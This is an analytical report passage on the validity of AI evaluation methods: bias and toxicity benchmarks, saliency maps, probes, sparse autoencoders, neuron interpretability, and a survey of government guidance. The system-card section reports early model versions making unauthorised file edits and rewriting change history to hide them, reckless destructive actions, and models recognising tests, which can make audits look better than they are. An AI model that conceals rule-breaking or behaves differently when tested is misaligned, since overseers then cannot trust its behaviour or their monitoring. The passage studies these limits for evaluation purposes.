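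BBQ also produces a separate bias score. According to Desai and colleagues, however, BBQ accuracy was the only bias result reported for GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026, and one of two for Claude Opus 4.6. A simple calculation shows why accuracy is a poor substitute. Two hypothetical models answer 1,000 ambiguous questions:

| | Correct | Wrong, follows the stereotype | Wrong, goes against it |
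|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| Model B | 800 | 100 | 100 |

Model A is more accurate, but all of its mistakes follow stereotypes. Model B makes twice as many mistakes, but they lean neither toward stereotypes nor against them, which suggests poor reasoning more than prejudice. A company that wants to avoid stereotyping its customers needs to look at the last two columns.

Researchers also dispute what such tests are meant to measure. In 2020, Blodgett and colleagues reviewed how language technology researchers use the word "bias". They found that its meanings ranged from stereotypes to the unfair distribution of jobs, often with only a brief or vague explanation. In 2021, another team led by Blodgett examined four widely used fairness benchmarks and catalogued their faults, including the lack of a clear account of what they measured. A better formula for the score can't fix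 this problem, which is the missing definition in step 2 of the fit check.

Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, tested whether short, artificial questions predict bias in realistic writing. They adapted three tests of gender stereotypes about jobs from existing benchmarks. In one, the model has to say whom "she" refers to in a sentence about a physician and a secretary. They then had seven models write descriptions of imaginary customers, exercises for English learners, and bedtime stories about children who grow up to do one of 40 jobs.

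They scored each kind of writing in three ways. Suppose a model writes 30 stories about nurses, 27 with a girl as the main character, and 30 about carpenters, 27 with a boy.

- Neutrality is the average gap between the shares of male and female characters, ignoring direction. Here it is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for both jobs, so the average is 0.8.
- Skew keeps the direction. It is −0.8 for nurses and +0.8 for carpenters, which averages 0.
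- Stereotype is the share of stories that match the stereotype minus the share that contradict it, which is 0.8.

A developer who reported only skew could truthfully describe these stories as perfectly balanced.

Lum and colleagues tested three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, and the middle-sized one appeared the least biased on all three artificial tests. In the realistic tasks, it was the least biased in two of nine comparisons (three kinds of writing, each scored in three ways). Picking a model at random would have identified the least biased one in three of the nine on average. The results for four Google models were similar.

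The study covers only gender and occupation, uses models that are now old, and didn't test BBQ, although Lum and colleagues criticise BBQ's questions as unrealistic. It therefore doesn't prove that a current model's BBQ score is uninformative, but it does mean that anyone who uses such a score to predict bias in a chatbot's everyday writing needs evidence that the score predicts it.

Results from the three realistic writing tasks differed from one another almost as much as they differed from the artificial test results, so a model that wrote balanced bedtime stories might still write stereotyped customer descriptions. Lum and colleagues conclude that each use needs its own test. A publisher of children's books should test stories, ideally with the prompts its staff use.

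### Toxicity classifiers as a measure of safety

A toxicity classifier is a program that scores how likely people are to find a text rude or abusive, usually from 0 to 1. Websites use these programs to help moderate comments. Researchers also run them on a language model's output and report the average score as a measure of safety.

Rudeness is different from danger. A polite reply that tells someone with chest pain to wait until Monday would probably get a low toxicity score, while a sympathetic reply full of swear words might get a high one. Yu and colleagues also note that if a model's average toxicity score falls from 0.48 to 0.23, people's exposure to harm hasn't necessarily halved, because researchers usually haven't validated the scale against real outcomes.

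An average score can improve while abusive replies become more common. If every one of a model's 1,000 replies scores 0.10, the average is 0.10. If a new version scores 0.05 on 950 replies and 0.95 on the other 50, the average falls to 0.095, but 50 customers have received an abusive reply. A company should set a threshold, count the replies above it and have people read a sample from above and below it.

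Toxicity classifiers can also affect a benchmark before anyone tests a model. HarmEval's developers kept only prompts that one such classifier, Perspective API, gave a toxicity score of at least 0.7. Khan and Hadfield-Menell observe that this selected prompts with offensive wording rather than prompts whose responses are clearly safe or unsafe. Of the four prompt sets they compared for scorer disagreement, HarmEval's produced the most.

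Accuracy figures for toxicity detection need a negative control too. In Civil Comments, a dataset that researchers use to test toxicity detectors, 89.2% of the online comments are labelled as not toxic. A program that calls every comment harmless would therefore be 89.2% accurate without detecting any abuse.

### What a benchmark score can support

One sound use of a benchmark is to rank models that differ widely. If a buyer runs the same prompts and scorer on two models, and one gives unsafe responses ten times as often, the buyer has good reason to prefer the other for uses like those in the prompts. For models with similar scores, Khan and Hadfield-Menell's results suggest repeating the comparison with a second scorer. If the order changes, the test can't separate them.

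A developer can also use a benchmark to check whether an update has made a model worse. This works only if the scorer, including the version of the judge, stays the same. If the judge and the model change together, the developer can't tell which of them changed the score. As in robustness testing, a failure is more informative than a pass, because the developer can read the failed response.

Agreement between separate tests can support a somewhat broader claim than one test alone. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72, after allowing for general knowledge, between scores on AgentHarm and on another test of whether models comply with harmful requests, though the plausible range was wide (0.17 to 0.97). Together, the two tests are reasonable evidence about compliance with harmful requests, but not about privacy, bias or bad medical advice.

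A model with a perfect score on a safety benchmark can still produce many unsafe responses. If it gives no unsafe responses to 300 prompts, its true failure rate on prompts of the same kind could be as high as 1% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). At that rate, a service that receives 50,000 such requests a month would produce about 500 unsafe responses a month. This calculation assumes that the 300 prompts are a random sample of what users will ask, which is almost never true of a published list of prompts.

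A developer with that result could write, "Our model gave no specific harmful details in response to these 300 single-message requests in English, according to this judge and these instructions." A bank could then see that it still has to test longer conversations, other languages and its own customers' questions.

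## Readings from inside a model used as evidence of safety

Benchmarks evaluate a model's written output. Developers can also record the numbers inside the network while it works, and Anthropic now cites such readings in its safety assessments. A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer uses weights, which are numbers that training adjusts, to compute a new list of numbers called activations. A language model may produce several thousand activations per layer for a single word, and people can't interpret them without a tool.

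Anyone who relies on such a tool needs to know whether it has detected the claimed property in the same model, in cases where researchers already knew the answer. Few of these tools have passed that test for the properties that matter most to safety.

### Saliency maps and random weights

A saliency map shows which parts of an image most influenced a classifier's score for a chosen label, with the most influential areas brightest. The simplest version measures how much a slight change to each pixel would change that score. Early maps showed roughly where in a photograph the classifier had found an object. A map for "dog" that highlights the dog looks like good evidence that the classifier has learned to recognize dogs.

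*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) describes a way to test whether a saliency map explains a classifier. Everything a classifier has learned is in its weights, so a map that explains it should change when the weights do. The paper's simplest example is a model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its explanation is the pair of weights, which show how strongly the output responds to each input. If the weights change from 3 and 1 to −2 and 5, the explanation must change too.

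Researchers tested saliency maps, which are meant to show the parts of an image that influenced a classifier's output. They replaced the classifiers' trained weights with random ones, sometimes all at once and sometimes one layer at a time, and checked whether the maps changed. In a second test, they trained a classifier on shuffled labels, so that it couldn't learn what a dog looks like. Some maps barely changed. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) names guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM among the methods that failed. These methods' maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines and needs no training. People saw the outline of a dog and assumed that the classifier had recognised the dog.

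*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the test also has a weakness, because its result depends on the images and the task. If a photograph contains one prominent object, even a random network's map may highlight it. The researchers therefore made images containing both a digit and a shape, and trained one classifier to name the digit and another to name the shape. That way, they knew which object each map should highlight. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test.

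Failing the original test is therefore a reason to suspect a method, but it doesn't prove the method useless. Passing the two-object test is better evidence, though only for similar tasks. Nobody knows the correct map for ordinary photographs.

### Chest X-rays

A saliency map laid over an X-ray could show a radiologist why software suspects pneumonia. In 2022, Saporta and colleagues applied seven methods of making such maps to several network designs and tested whether the maps point to the places radiologists would mark. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, a study of glaucoma diagnosis, reports that Grad-CAM did best of the seven, but that the maps from all seven differed significantly from the human benchmark. It also describes a test of eight methods by Arun and colleagues, who concluded that saliency maps need more scrutiny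 before anyone uses them in medical imaging.

These results are a good reason not to use the maps to locate disease. They are weaker evidence about whether the maps explain the software, as *MedicalPatchNet*, a paper on a different design for X-ray classifiers, points out. When a heart is enlarged, a radiologist outlines all of it, while a map may highlight only the edges that helped the network decide. Suppose the outline covers 10,000 pixels and the map highlights 2,000 of them. A common measure of overlap divides the shared area by the combined area, which gives 20%, a poor score even if the network did rely on those edges.

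The opposite error, trusting a map because it looks plausible, is more dangerous. X-rays often carry a letter marking the left or right side of the body, and a network might learn to predict fractures from that letter. If it did, a map that highlighted the bone would be wrong about the network, even though a radiologist would also look at the bone, and the correct map would highlight the letter, however absurd that looked.

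Another approach reveals an X-ray gradually, starting with the areas the map ranks highest, and records how quickly the classifier's prediction returns. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* used this measure to compare seven methods with a mask that revealed areas at random, which scored 0.683. Only two methods beat that, and the better one scored 0.735. Grad-CAM scored 0.594, worse than the random mask, although it came first when the standard was a radiologist's marking. But its maps looked more focused than those of the top-scoring method, and the researchers advise caution about the measure.

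A hospital worried about the letter can cover it and run the software again. If the prediction changes, the software was using the letter, whatever the map showed. The map is still useful if it led somebody to try covering the letter.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Linear probes are common in work on language models, though researchers first used them on image networks, to see how well each layer separated the categories. To build a probe for harmful requests, researchers label a set of requests as harmful or harmless, record the model's activations for each, and fit a weight to every activation. The probe's score is the sum of the activations multiplied by their weights. If a layer had only three activations, (2, 0, 1), and the weights were 0.5, −1 and 3, the score would be 1 + 0 + 3 = 4. A score above some threshold counts as harmful. An accurate probe shows that the information is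 present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels. It represents each set of the model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a list of many thousands, then rebuilds the original activations from those few. A person or another language model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and names it, for example "strategic manipulation". For a new text, the tool returns a short list of active features. In 2023, Anthropic researchers used a sparse autoencoder on a small, single-layer language model and found the features easier to interpret than the model's neurons, the individual units that produce activations.

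If the features found by sparse autoencoders are real building blocks of the model's thinking, they should help with practical tasks. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 by trying to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They trained detectors on some prompts and tested them on new kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect and did better than detectors built from a few meaningful features. The team had expected the feature-based detectors to be less easily misled by accidental patterns in the training prompts. Partly because of this result, they gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

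*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found something similar. Autoencoders at first seemed good at finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods without them achieved similar results. The paper also reviews earlier successes, such as using features to find and remove bias in a classifier. It calls them promising but notes that each came from a detailed study of a single example, and that the studies varied in how rigorously they compared the features with alternatives.

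DeepMind's test has the right form because the researchers knew which prompts were harmful. It supports using a probe on that model for similar requests. It doesn't validate a probe for deception, where labelled examples are much harder to get. Researchers can instruct a model to lie and record its activations, but a model that lies when instructed may differ internally from one that deceives people without being told to.

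Autoencoders might still be more useful than probes when nobody knows what to look for, since a probe can detect only the property its training data was labeled for. But then it matters a great deal whether the autoencoder's features are real.

### Autoencoders on networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied Adebayo's idea to autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models in many sizes, and on copies of those models with random weights. They then used two common measures of quality: how well the autoencoder rebuilds the activations, and how well an automatic system can describe each feature in words. In many settings, the random models' scores were similar to those of the trained ones.

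A random network hasn't learned anything about language, but the text it receives still has patterns. A feature that responds to the word "bank" would be easy to describe even if the network only passed the word along. Heap and colleagues therefore consider the usual scores useful but insufficient, and want researchers to routinely run a random network for comparison.

One measure does distinguish trained networks from random ones. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examines how the features entering one part of a layer affect the features leaving it. The computation is sparse if each outgoing feature depends on only a few incoming ones. In the experiments, it was always substantially sparser in trained networks than in random ones. This is evidence that autoencoders can pick up structure that comes from training, although it doesn't show that any particular feature is labeled correctly.

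The most direct test of sparse autoencoders uses data whose features are already known. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from features they had chosen, and the autoencoders found 9% of those features. The figure doesn't carry over directly to real models, whose features may be easier or harder to find. But if an autoencoder can miss most of the features present, a list of active features that includes nothing about deception is poor evidence that the model isn't deceiving anyone.

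### The case for single neurons

Researchers turned to autoencoders because individual neurons seemed too hard to interpret. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Several studies in 2026 suggest that researchers gave up on neurons too early.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers can trace what leads to a model's output using about as few neurons as autoencoder features. In October, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that most neurons are understandable. Taking each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that in one open model, Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a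 project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even on its most generous measure.

Cammarata warns against relying too heavily on the 90% figure, because it depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as a single job. A neuron that responds to the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages, and someone has to decide whether responding to both is one job or two.

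Other researchers have tested parts of the argument. Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that short descriptions can predict when neurons fire. It also reports that keeping only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in the relevant parts of one model raised the model's prediction error by just 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated this measurement on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons per word, and the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about 20 times as many as the smallest. Even if each neuron is readable, the full explanation of one output may become too long for a person to check.

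In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, studied what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer. An automatic description of when this neuron fires doesn't mention John, which shows that an understandable neuron can still have a misleading label.

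All of this concerns legibility, not safety. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) comes closer to addressing safety. They used neurons to detect harmful text, which generally worked better than a keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also found that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours that researchers had planted in models. Because the researchers knew what they had planted, this is good evidence that neurons can help find such behaviours in those models.

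It is less clear what happens with a different model or an unusual request. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) accepts that at least some of Goodfire's findings probably apply to the leading companies' private models, but points out that people turned to interpretability largely to anticipate unexpected behaviour. A description that predicts a neuron well on ordinary text may fail when the model behaves unexpectedly.

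### Internal readings in system cards

Anthropic's 2026 system cards show how quickly these readings have moved from experiment into safety assessment. In February, Anthropic wrote in the Claude Opus 4.6 card that it had "experimented with" several interpretability methods, including autoencoder features, as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour.

Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gave these readings a larger role. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the card's methods, describes an autoencoder trained on one layer about two-thirds of the way through the network, with features named "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". An automated system also sampled transcripts during training and flagged some using features for deception and similar concepts.

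In a few internal tests, early versions of the model broke a rule and then tried to hide it. One version found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, then altered the project's change history to conceal the edits. Ken Huang's newsletter on agentic AI quotes the finding that "features associated with concealment, strategic manipulation, and avoiding suspicion" were active during the model's reasoning in these cases.

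The reading matches what the researchers saw the model do, which counts in the tool's favour. But the researchers already knew about the concealment, so these cases can't show how often the tool would miss it. The cases also don't show what the features respond to. A feature named "concealment" might activate on any text about change histories and permissions. Researchers could test this by giving the model permission to rewrite the history and checking whether the feature still activates.

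Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 reports in its executive summary that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses "indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive". This claim goes further than reporting that a feature was active. A model that has just read a rule will probably represent it internally whether or not it obeys, so the claim needs a comparison with cases in which the model read the same rule and followed it.

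Another limit reported in the June card is that Mythos 5 often recognised that it was being tested or graded, and didn't always mention this in its written reasoning. Anthropic's researchers measured this awareness inside the model and also tried suppressing it. They found less awareness of grading in deployment settings, as one would expect. This negative control gives some reason to think that the measurement responds to what it is meant to measure.

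The November card for Mythos 5.2 reports a single figure for awareness of being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, explains how Anthropic obtained it. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript of a behavioural audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect the model's awareness to a concrete choice it made. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

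cheema's main complaint is that the card says almost nothing about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. If Mythos 5.2 behaves better when it suspects a test, the audit makes it look safer than it is. If the suspicion only makes it write more carefully, the audit may be fairly accurate. The 43% can't distinguish between these possibilities. A comparison of behaviour with the awareness present and suppressed would be more informative, provided that the suppression doesn't damage the model in other ways.

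In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that severe hidden misalignment across a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and gives its alignment assessment as one of several reasons. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The assessment combines internal readings with a much larger body of behavioural tests, so the argument doesn't depend entirely on an autoencoder. Still, the readings now help support a claim that something is absent, and the evidence that they are reliable is weakest for claims of that kind.

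### Finding problems and ruling them out

An internal reading is most useful as a lead that someone can check by other means. In *Natural language autoencoders*, Anthropic trains Claude to describe its own activations in words. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the descriptions helped researchers find the training data responsible. The researchers did not have to trust the descriptions, because they could look at the data. Anthropic acknowledges that such descriptions are hard to judge when no one knows what the model was really "thinking".

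Developers have good reason to collect this evidence before anyone has validated it, because behavioural tests are getting weaker. Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that more of a model's reasoning may now take place without appearing in its text. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Developers who wait for perfect tools will have to rely on behavioural tests, which models increasingly recognise as tests.

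Developers sometimes use "unlearning" methods to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, then check that it is gone by asking the model questions. Shone and Dunlap tested several of these methods on models meant to have lost hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, but they would have passed a benchmark that treats wrong answers as evidence of removal.

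This argument supports using the readings to look for problems, but not treating a reading that flags nothing as proof that there are none. Suppose a probe catches 90% of the deceptive transcripts that researchers have planted and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. A company runs it on 10,000 transcripts, of which 10 are deceptive. The probe flags 9 of those and misses one, and it also flags about 100 honest ones. Although most of its alarms are false, the tool is well worth having, because the company finds 9 real cases by reading only about 109 transcripts.

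Now suppose that the model's own deception differs from the planted kind, and the probe catches only 3 of the 10 cases. The company will still see roughly 100 alarms and find a few real cases, so it may not notice the problem. If it reports that its monitoring would have caught 90% of deception, it will be wrong, because the probe missed 7 cases instead of the expected 1.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved, over the year to December 2025, from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks towards specific problems on which it can measure progress. For a monitoring tool, one such measure is the share of planted cases it misses. A developer who cites a lack of detections as evidence of safety should publish that share, along with how the cases were planted and in which model.

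## A survey of government AI guidance that recommends mismatched tools

Government guidance on testing AI deals mostly with fairness and explanation. Of the 18 sets of guidance and software that Kaye and Dixon studied in detail for *Risky Analysis*, all cover fairness and 17 cover explanation. Their survey, published in December 2023, is the main attempt to count how often such guidance recommends unsuitable tools. They found that seven of the 18, or 39%, did. This is a reasonable count of official documents that name certain disputed tools, but a poor estimate of how many give bad advice.

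### How Kaye and Dixon counted

Kaye and Dixon had reviewed more than 30 items by the time they finished their research at the end of October 2023. Eighteen met their definition of an AI governance tool, which covers anything for "mapping, measuring, or managing AI systems and their risks" that puts principles of trustworthy AI into practice. They left out laws and companies' own tools, but the 18 still vary widely and include testing software from Singapore, a yes-or-no questionnaire from Dubai and the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

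The survey looked for three methods that researchers had criticised: SHAP, LIME and the four-fifths rule. Only one of the 18 documents mentions the four-fifths rule by name, so the survey also counted any document that named one of three fairness toolkits linked to the rule. These were Aequitas, AI Fairness 360 and BlackBoxAuditing, whose method for "repairing" data comes from the 2015 paper in which Feldman and colleagues turned the rule into a formula. Including the toolkits was the best part of the design, because an official who recommends one may not know that it contains a threshold from American hiring.

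A document counted if it mentioned, recommended or incorporated any of these methods or toolkits.

### The seven cases

Singapore's AI Verify goes furthest because it is software that companies run on their own models. One component uses SHAP to show how inputs affect a model's predictions. A 2022 invitation to join the pilot also listed AI Fairness 360 as part of the package. The documentation warns that passing AI Verify's tests doesn't guarantee a system is free from bias, but this warning applies to the whole toolkit, not to SHAP specifically.

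The Inter-American Development Bank, which lends to governments in Latin America and the Caribbean, published a data science handbook in 2020. The handbook presents SHAP as a way to explain deep neural networks and covers it in a detailed workbook section. The same collection includes a case study of an audit of Laura, a system that predicts clinical risk, which mentions Aequitas but also notes that some numerical methods don't reflect the social and cultural context. Kaye and Dixon's final table lists the bank only for Shapley values.

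Chile's public purchasing agency, ChileCompra, issued standard bidding terms for AI projects in December 2022. The terms mention LIME as a possible way to explain a system. They also mention the What-If Tool, originally from Google, whose documentation includes a demonstration with SHAP. These terms have more practical force than most of the other documents because agencies use them to buy systems. Chile's National Health Fund and its Public Criminal Defender's Office took part in the pilot.

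The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator, developed its Veritas guidance with banks and technology companies. The 2022 version describes AI Fairness 360 and Aequitas as commonly used tools and refers to the four-fifths rule as a measure of disparate impact, making it the only document in the survey that names the rule. An earlier Veritas paper, from 2020, says that firms could use LIME or SHAP, but warns that such techniques "may themselves introduce bias". It also says that every fairness measure has limitations and that the right choice depends on the context. In *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*, Andrews reports Kaye's caution that the researchers didn't know enough about the authority's tool to say how much the reference to the rule affected how it worked.

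In India, the government policy body NITI Aayog briefly mentions SHAP and LIME in a 2021 paper on principles for responsible AI.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published an accountability framework for AI in 2021. It names AI Fairness 360 as an example of "guidance on incorporating ethical principles" such as fairness and safety. Kaye and Dixon don't report that the framework recommends any particular metric from the toolkit or mentions the four-fifths rule.

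The last case is the online catalogue of AI tools and metrics run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. Kaye and Dixon found 15 entries in it that involved the disputed methods, but counted the catalogue as one case.

### Totals that don't match

*Risky Analysis* gives the number of OECD entries as "at least 12" in one finding and 15 in the appendix. The two figures can be reconciled because nine entries involve Shapley values and three involve LIME, which makes 12, and the three fairness toolkits bring the total to 15.

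The 15 entries represent fewer than 15 separate problems. SHAP and LIME each appear twice because the catalogue lists them as both tools and metrics. Two other entries, Data Shapley and Beta Shapley, use Shapley's formula to value training data rather than to explain a model's outputs. They treat each piece of data as a player, measuring how much it contributes to the model's performance, so criticisms of SHAP as an explanation of a refused loan don't automatically apply to them. Excluding the duplicates and these two entries leaves 11 methods or toolkits.

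According to the main text, six tools from national governments mention SHAP or LIME, but the appendix lists only four: Chile's terms, the Indian paper, Veritas and AI Verify. Adding the development bank and the OECD would make six, but neither is a national government, and the main text counts the OECD separately.

Neither discrepancy changes the headline figure of seven in 18, but anyone who cites the smaller totals should say what they include.

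### What the count can't distinguish

The survey's biggest weakness is that it records whether a document names a tool, not how the document says to use it. LIME's developers designed it to explain individual predictions, so a Chilean agency that uses it for that purpose isn't using it off-label by Kaye and Dixon's definition. The agency might still be relying on LIME for something it does badly, such as working out what a patient would have to change to get a different decision. To find out, a researcher would have to compare the question each document recommends the tool for with the evidence that the tool can answer it.

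Counting AI Fairness 360 raises a similar problem. Kaye and Dixon include the toolkit because one of its algorithms, the disparate impact remover, cites Feldman's paper. But the toolkit contains several other methods for reducing bias, and an agency could use one of those without ever applying the four-fifths rule. Watkins and colleagues had found a better reason for concern, which was that the toolkit itself suggested a threshold of 0.8, but a document that names the toolkit doesn't necessarily recommend that threshold. Excluding AI Fairness 360 would remove only the GAO from the total, because the other documents that name the toolkit also name SHAP, LIME or Aequitas. That would leave six cases in 18, or 33%.

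The table shows how the share falls as each row adds a condition to the one above. It relies on Kaye and Dixon's descriptions of the documents.

| What a document must do to count | Cases left | Share of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Name a disputed method or toolkit | All seven | 39% |
| Do more than mention it briefly or as an example | Chile, development bank, Veritas, AI Verify, OECD | 28% |
| Give no warning about the methods and no disclaimer of endorsement | Chile, development bank, AI Verify | 17% |
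| Teach the method or build it in, not just say that people could use it | Development bank, AI Verify | 11% |

The third row is the closest to "recommends without a caveat". Some of these decisions are debatable. Someone who considers AI Verify's general disclaimer a sufficient warning would remove AI Verify too, leaving two cases in the third row and one in the fourth. Someone else might keep Veritas, because its warning about SHAP and LIME appeared in a different paper from its reference to the four-fifths rule.

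Other ways of counting would raise the share. Kaye and Dixon also reviewed a British government collection of AI testing techniques and noted that it included SHAP, but left the collection out of their 18 documents. They cite an Nvidia case study on credit risk that calls SHAP a popular framework for explaining AI. Britain says that including a case study isn't an endorsement, but the OECD doesn't endorse what it lists either, and Kaye and Dixon counted its catalogue. Counting both would give eight cases in 19, or 42%. The United States has four documents in the sample and Singapore has three, so counting each government or international body once would give six in 13, or 46%.

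Kaye and Dixon's search list was also short. Singapore's October 2023 catalogue of tests for generative AI is one of the 18, but it isn't one of the seven cases because none of its tests was on the list. It recommends TruthfulQA, BBQ and Perspective, which can mislead people in the ways described earlier, though it warns that its recommendations don't endorse the tests' reliability or validity.

Another problem with the 39% is that it depends on how specific each document is. Kaye and Dixon's comparison chart suggests that only eight of the 18 documents name any specific metric, code or software. Seven of those are the cases they counted, and the eighth is the catalogue for generative AI. With a slightly longer search list, they would have counted every document specific enough to name a measure as a problem, and none of the vaguer ones. Chile's terms count as a case even though they require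 agencies to choose fairness metrics that suit the problem. Dubai's questionnaire doesn't count, although it turns an organisation's own yes-or-no answers into unaudited scores for fairness and transparency.

The sample is also too small, and not random enough, to support an estimate for governments in general. Kaye and Dixon didn't draw the 18 at random because they wanted to include every region. Even in a random sample, seven cases in 18 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 20% to 61%.

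The survey doesn't show how many people followed the guidance. Kaye and Dixon say it isn't known how many users of these fairness tools understand the rule behind them. An agency could ignore a passing reference to LIME, but a single procurement document might influence dozens of contracts.

### How the finding grew in the retelling

Later descriptions of the survey made stronger claims than a count of names can support. Andrews wrote that more than a third of the tools had "critical flaws". VentureBeat reported that they included "faulty fixes" and that the GAO had "touted" AI Fairness 360, although the GAO had only given it as an example.

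Kaye used similar language in an interview, *How To Assess AI Governance Tools* (Hendrix, 2024), saying that 38% of the tools "included faulty AI fixes". Later in the interview, Kaye more accurately described the 38% as tools that mentioned SHAP or LIME, or suggested using them or automated methods based on the 80% rule.

A more careful summary would be that seven of 18 official documents named at least one of three disputed methods, or a toolkit linked to one of them. This is less alarming, but it still gives the publishers a reason to check their advice.

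### The OECD's reply

Karine Perset, who leads the OECD's work on AI governance, told Andrews that the organisation agreed with the concerns. She added that it couldn't vet every tool and didn't endorse or recommend those it listed, but was working on a way for people to report problems. Dixon, who had helped create the catalogue, told VentureBeat that the OECD was willing to work on improvements, and thought a concentrated effort could produce meaningful progress in AI governance tools within six months.

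The OECD catalogue presents its contents as tools to help people build trustworthy AI, so a disclaimer is a weaker defence for it than for a library, which can reasonably hold a book without agreeing with it. An official with no training in statistics may still take an OECD listing as a sign of quality.

### The OECD catalogue in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, two years after the survey, the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* still listed the disputed methods SHAP, LIME, Data Shapley and Beta Shapley among its metrics.

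The OECD entry on SHAP has become more favourable. In April 2024 it said that SHAP gives each input an importance value for a particular prediction, and mentioned the proof that SHAP's solution is unique. By February 2026 it was calling SHAP a "theoretically sound approach for interpreting complex models". Kaye and Dixon thought SHAP was most likely to mislead when used on complex models. The proof is sound, but it doesn't determine how the software should handle a missing input.

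The OECD says on the catalogue's information page that its staff vet submissions "to ensure accuracy and objectivity", but in a disclaimer at the bottom of the same page it says that the tools and metrics are "not vetted or endorsed". Both statements could be true if staff check a tool's description but not whether the tool works, though the OECD doesn't explain this on the page.

The catalogue now also collects some tools automatically, using a program that searches GitHub, a code-sharing website, for popular AI projects and submits them. ChatGPT fills in details such as a tool's purpose and intended users, which the OECD says are later reviewed. Selecting popular tools does little to address the problem Kaye and Dixon raised, because SHAP and LIME are among the most widely used explanation methods. The catalogue removes entries that nobody has updated for two years, but a recent update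 is not evidence that a tool suits a particular use.

A reader could easily mistake an automatic listing for an evaluation. On 3 September 2026, for example, the system added explainX, a toolkit for explaining opaque models. The OECD's *explainX/explainx* page includes an "AI Validation Analysis" and a "Validation Score" of 4 out of 5. The analysis connects the toolkit's stated goal and its developers' descriptions of its capabilities to the OECD's aims of explainability and fairness. It reports no test of whether the explanations are correct. The score appears to rate the relevance of the toolkit's advertised purpose, although the word "validation" suggests that somebody has checked the toolkit itself. The same page carries a disclaimer that the OECD hasn't vetted the toolkit.

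The analysis does warn that explainX cannot fully guarantee fairness. Users can also submit accounts of their experience with a tool, which could eventually provide some of the missing evidence, but nobody had submitted one for explainX.

### No repeat of the survey

Kaye and Dixon said they would update *Risky Analysis* regularly, and Kaye told Hendrix in January 2024 that there was already a list of additions for the next version. No one appears to have repeated the survey since. The 39% therefore describes a small group of documents as of late 2023 and cannot be taken as the current share of government guidance with this problem.

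A new survey could avoid most of the original's weaknesses by recording what each document recommends a tool for and whether it includes a warning. Two people should classify each document separately, since they may disagree about whether a document recommends a tool or only mentions it. They should also search for benchmarks such as BBQ, which Singapore was already recommending when the first survey ended.

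## How mismatched tools get into policy advice and audits

Kaye and Dixon counted official documents that name disputed tools, but a count can't show how the tools got into those documents. There are at least eight plausible causes. Establishing any one of them requires evidence that the condition exists and that it leads people to choose the wrong tool, but most studies examine only whether the condition exists.

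| Proposed cause | Does the condition exist? | Does it lead people to the wrong tool? |
|---|---|---|
| Words with several meanings | Yes, in laws and software documentation | Mostly argument |
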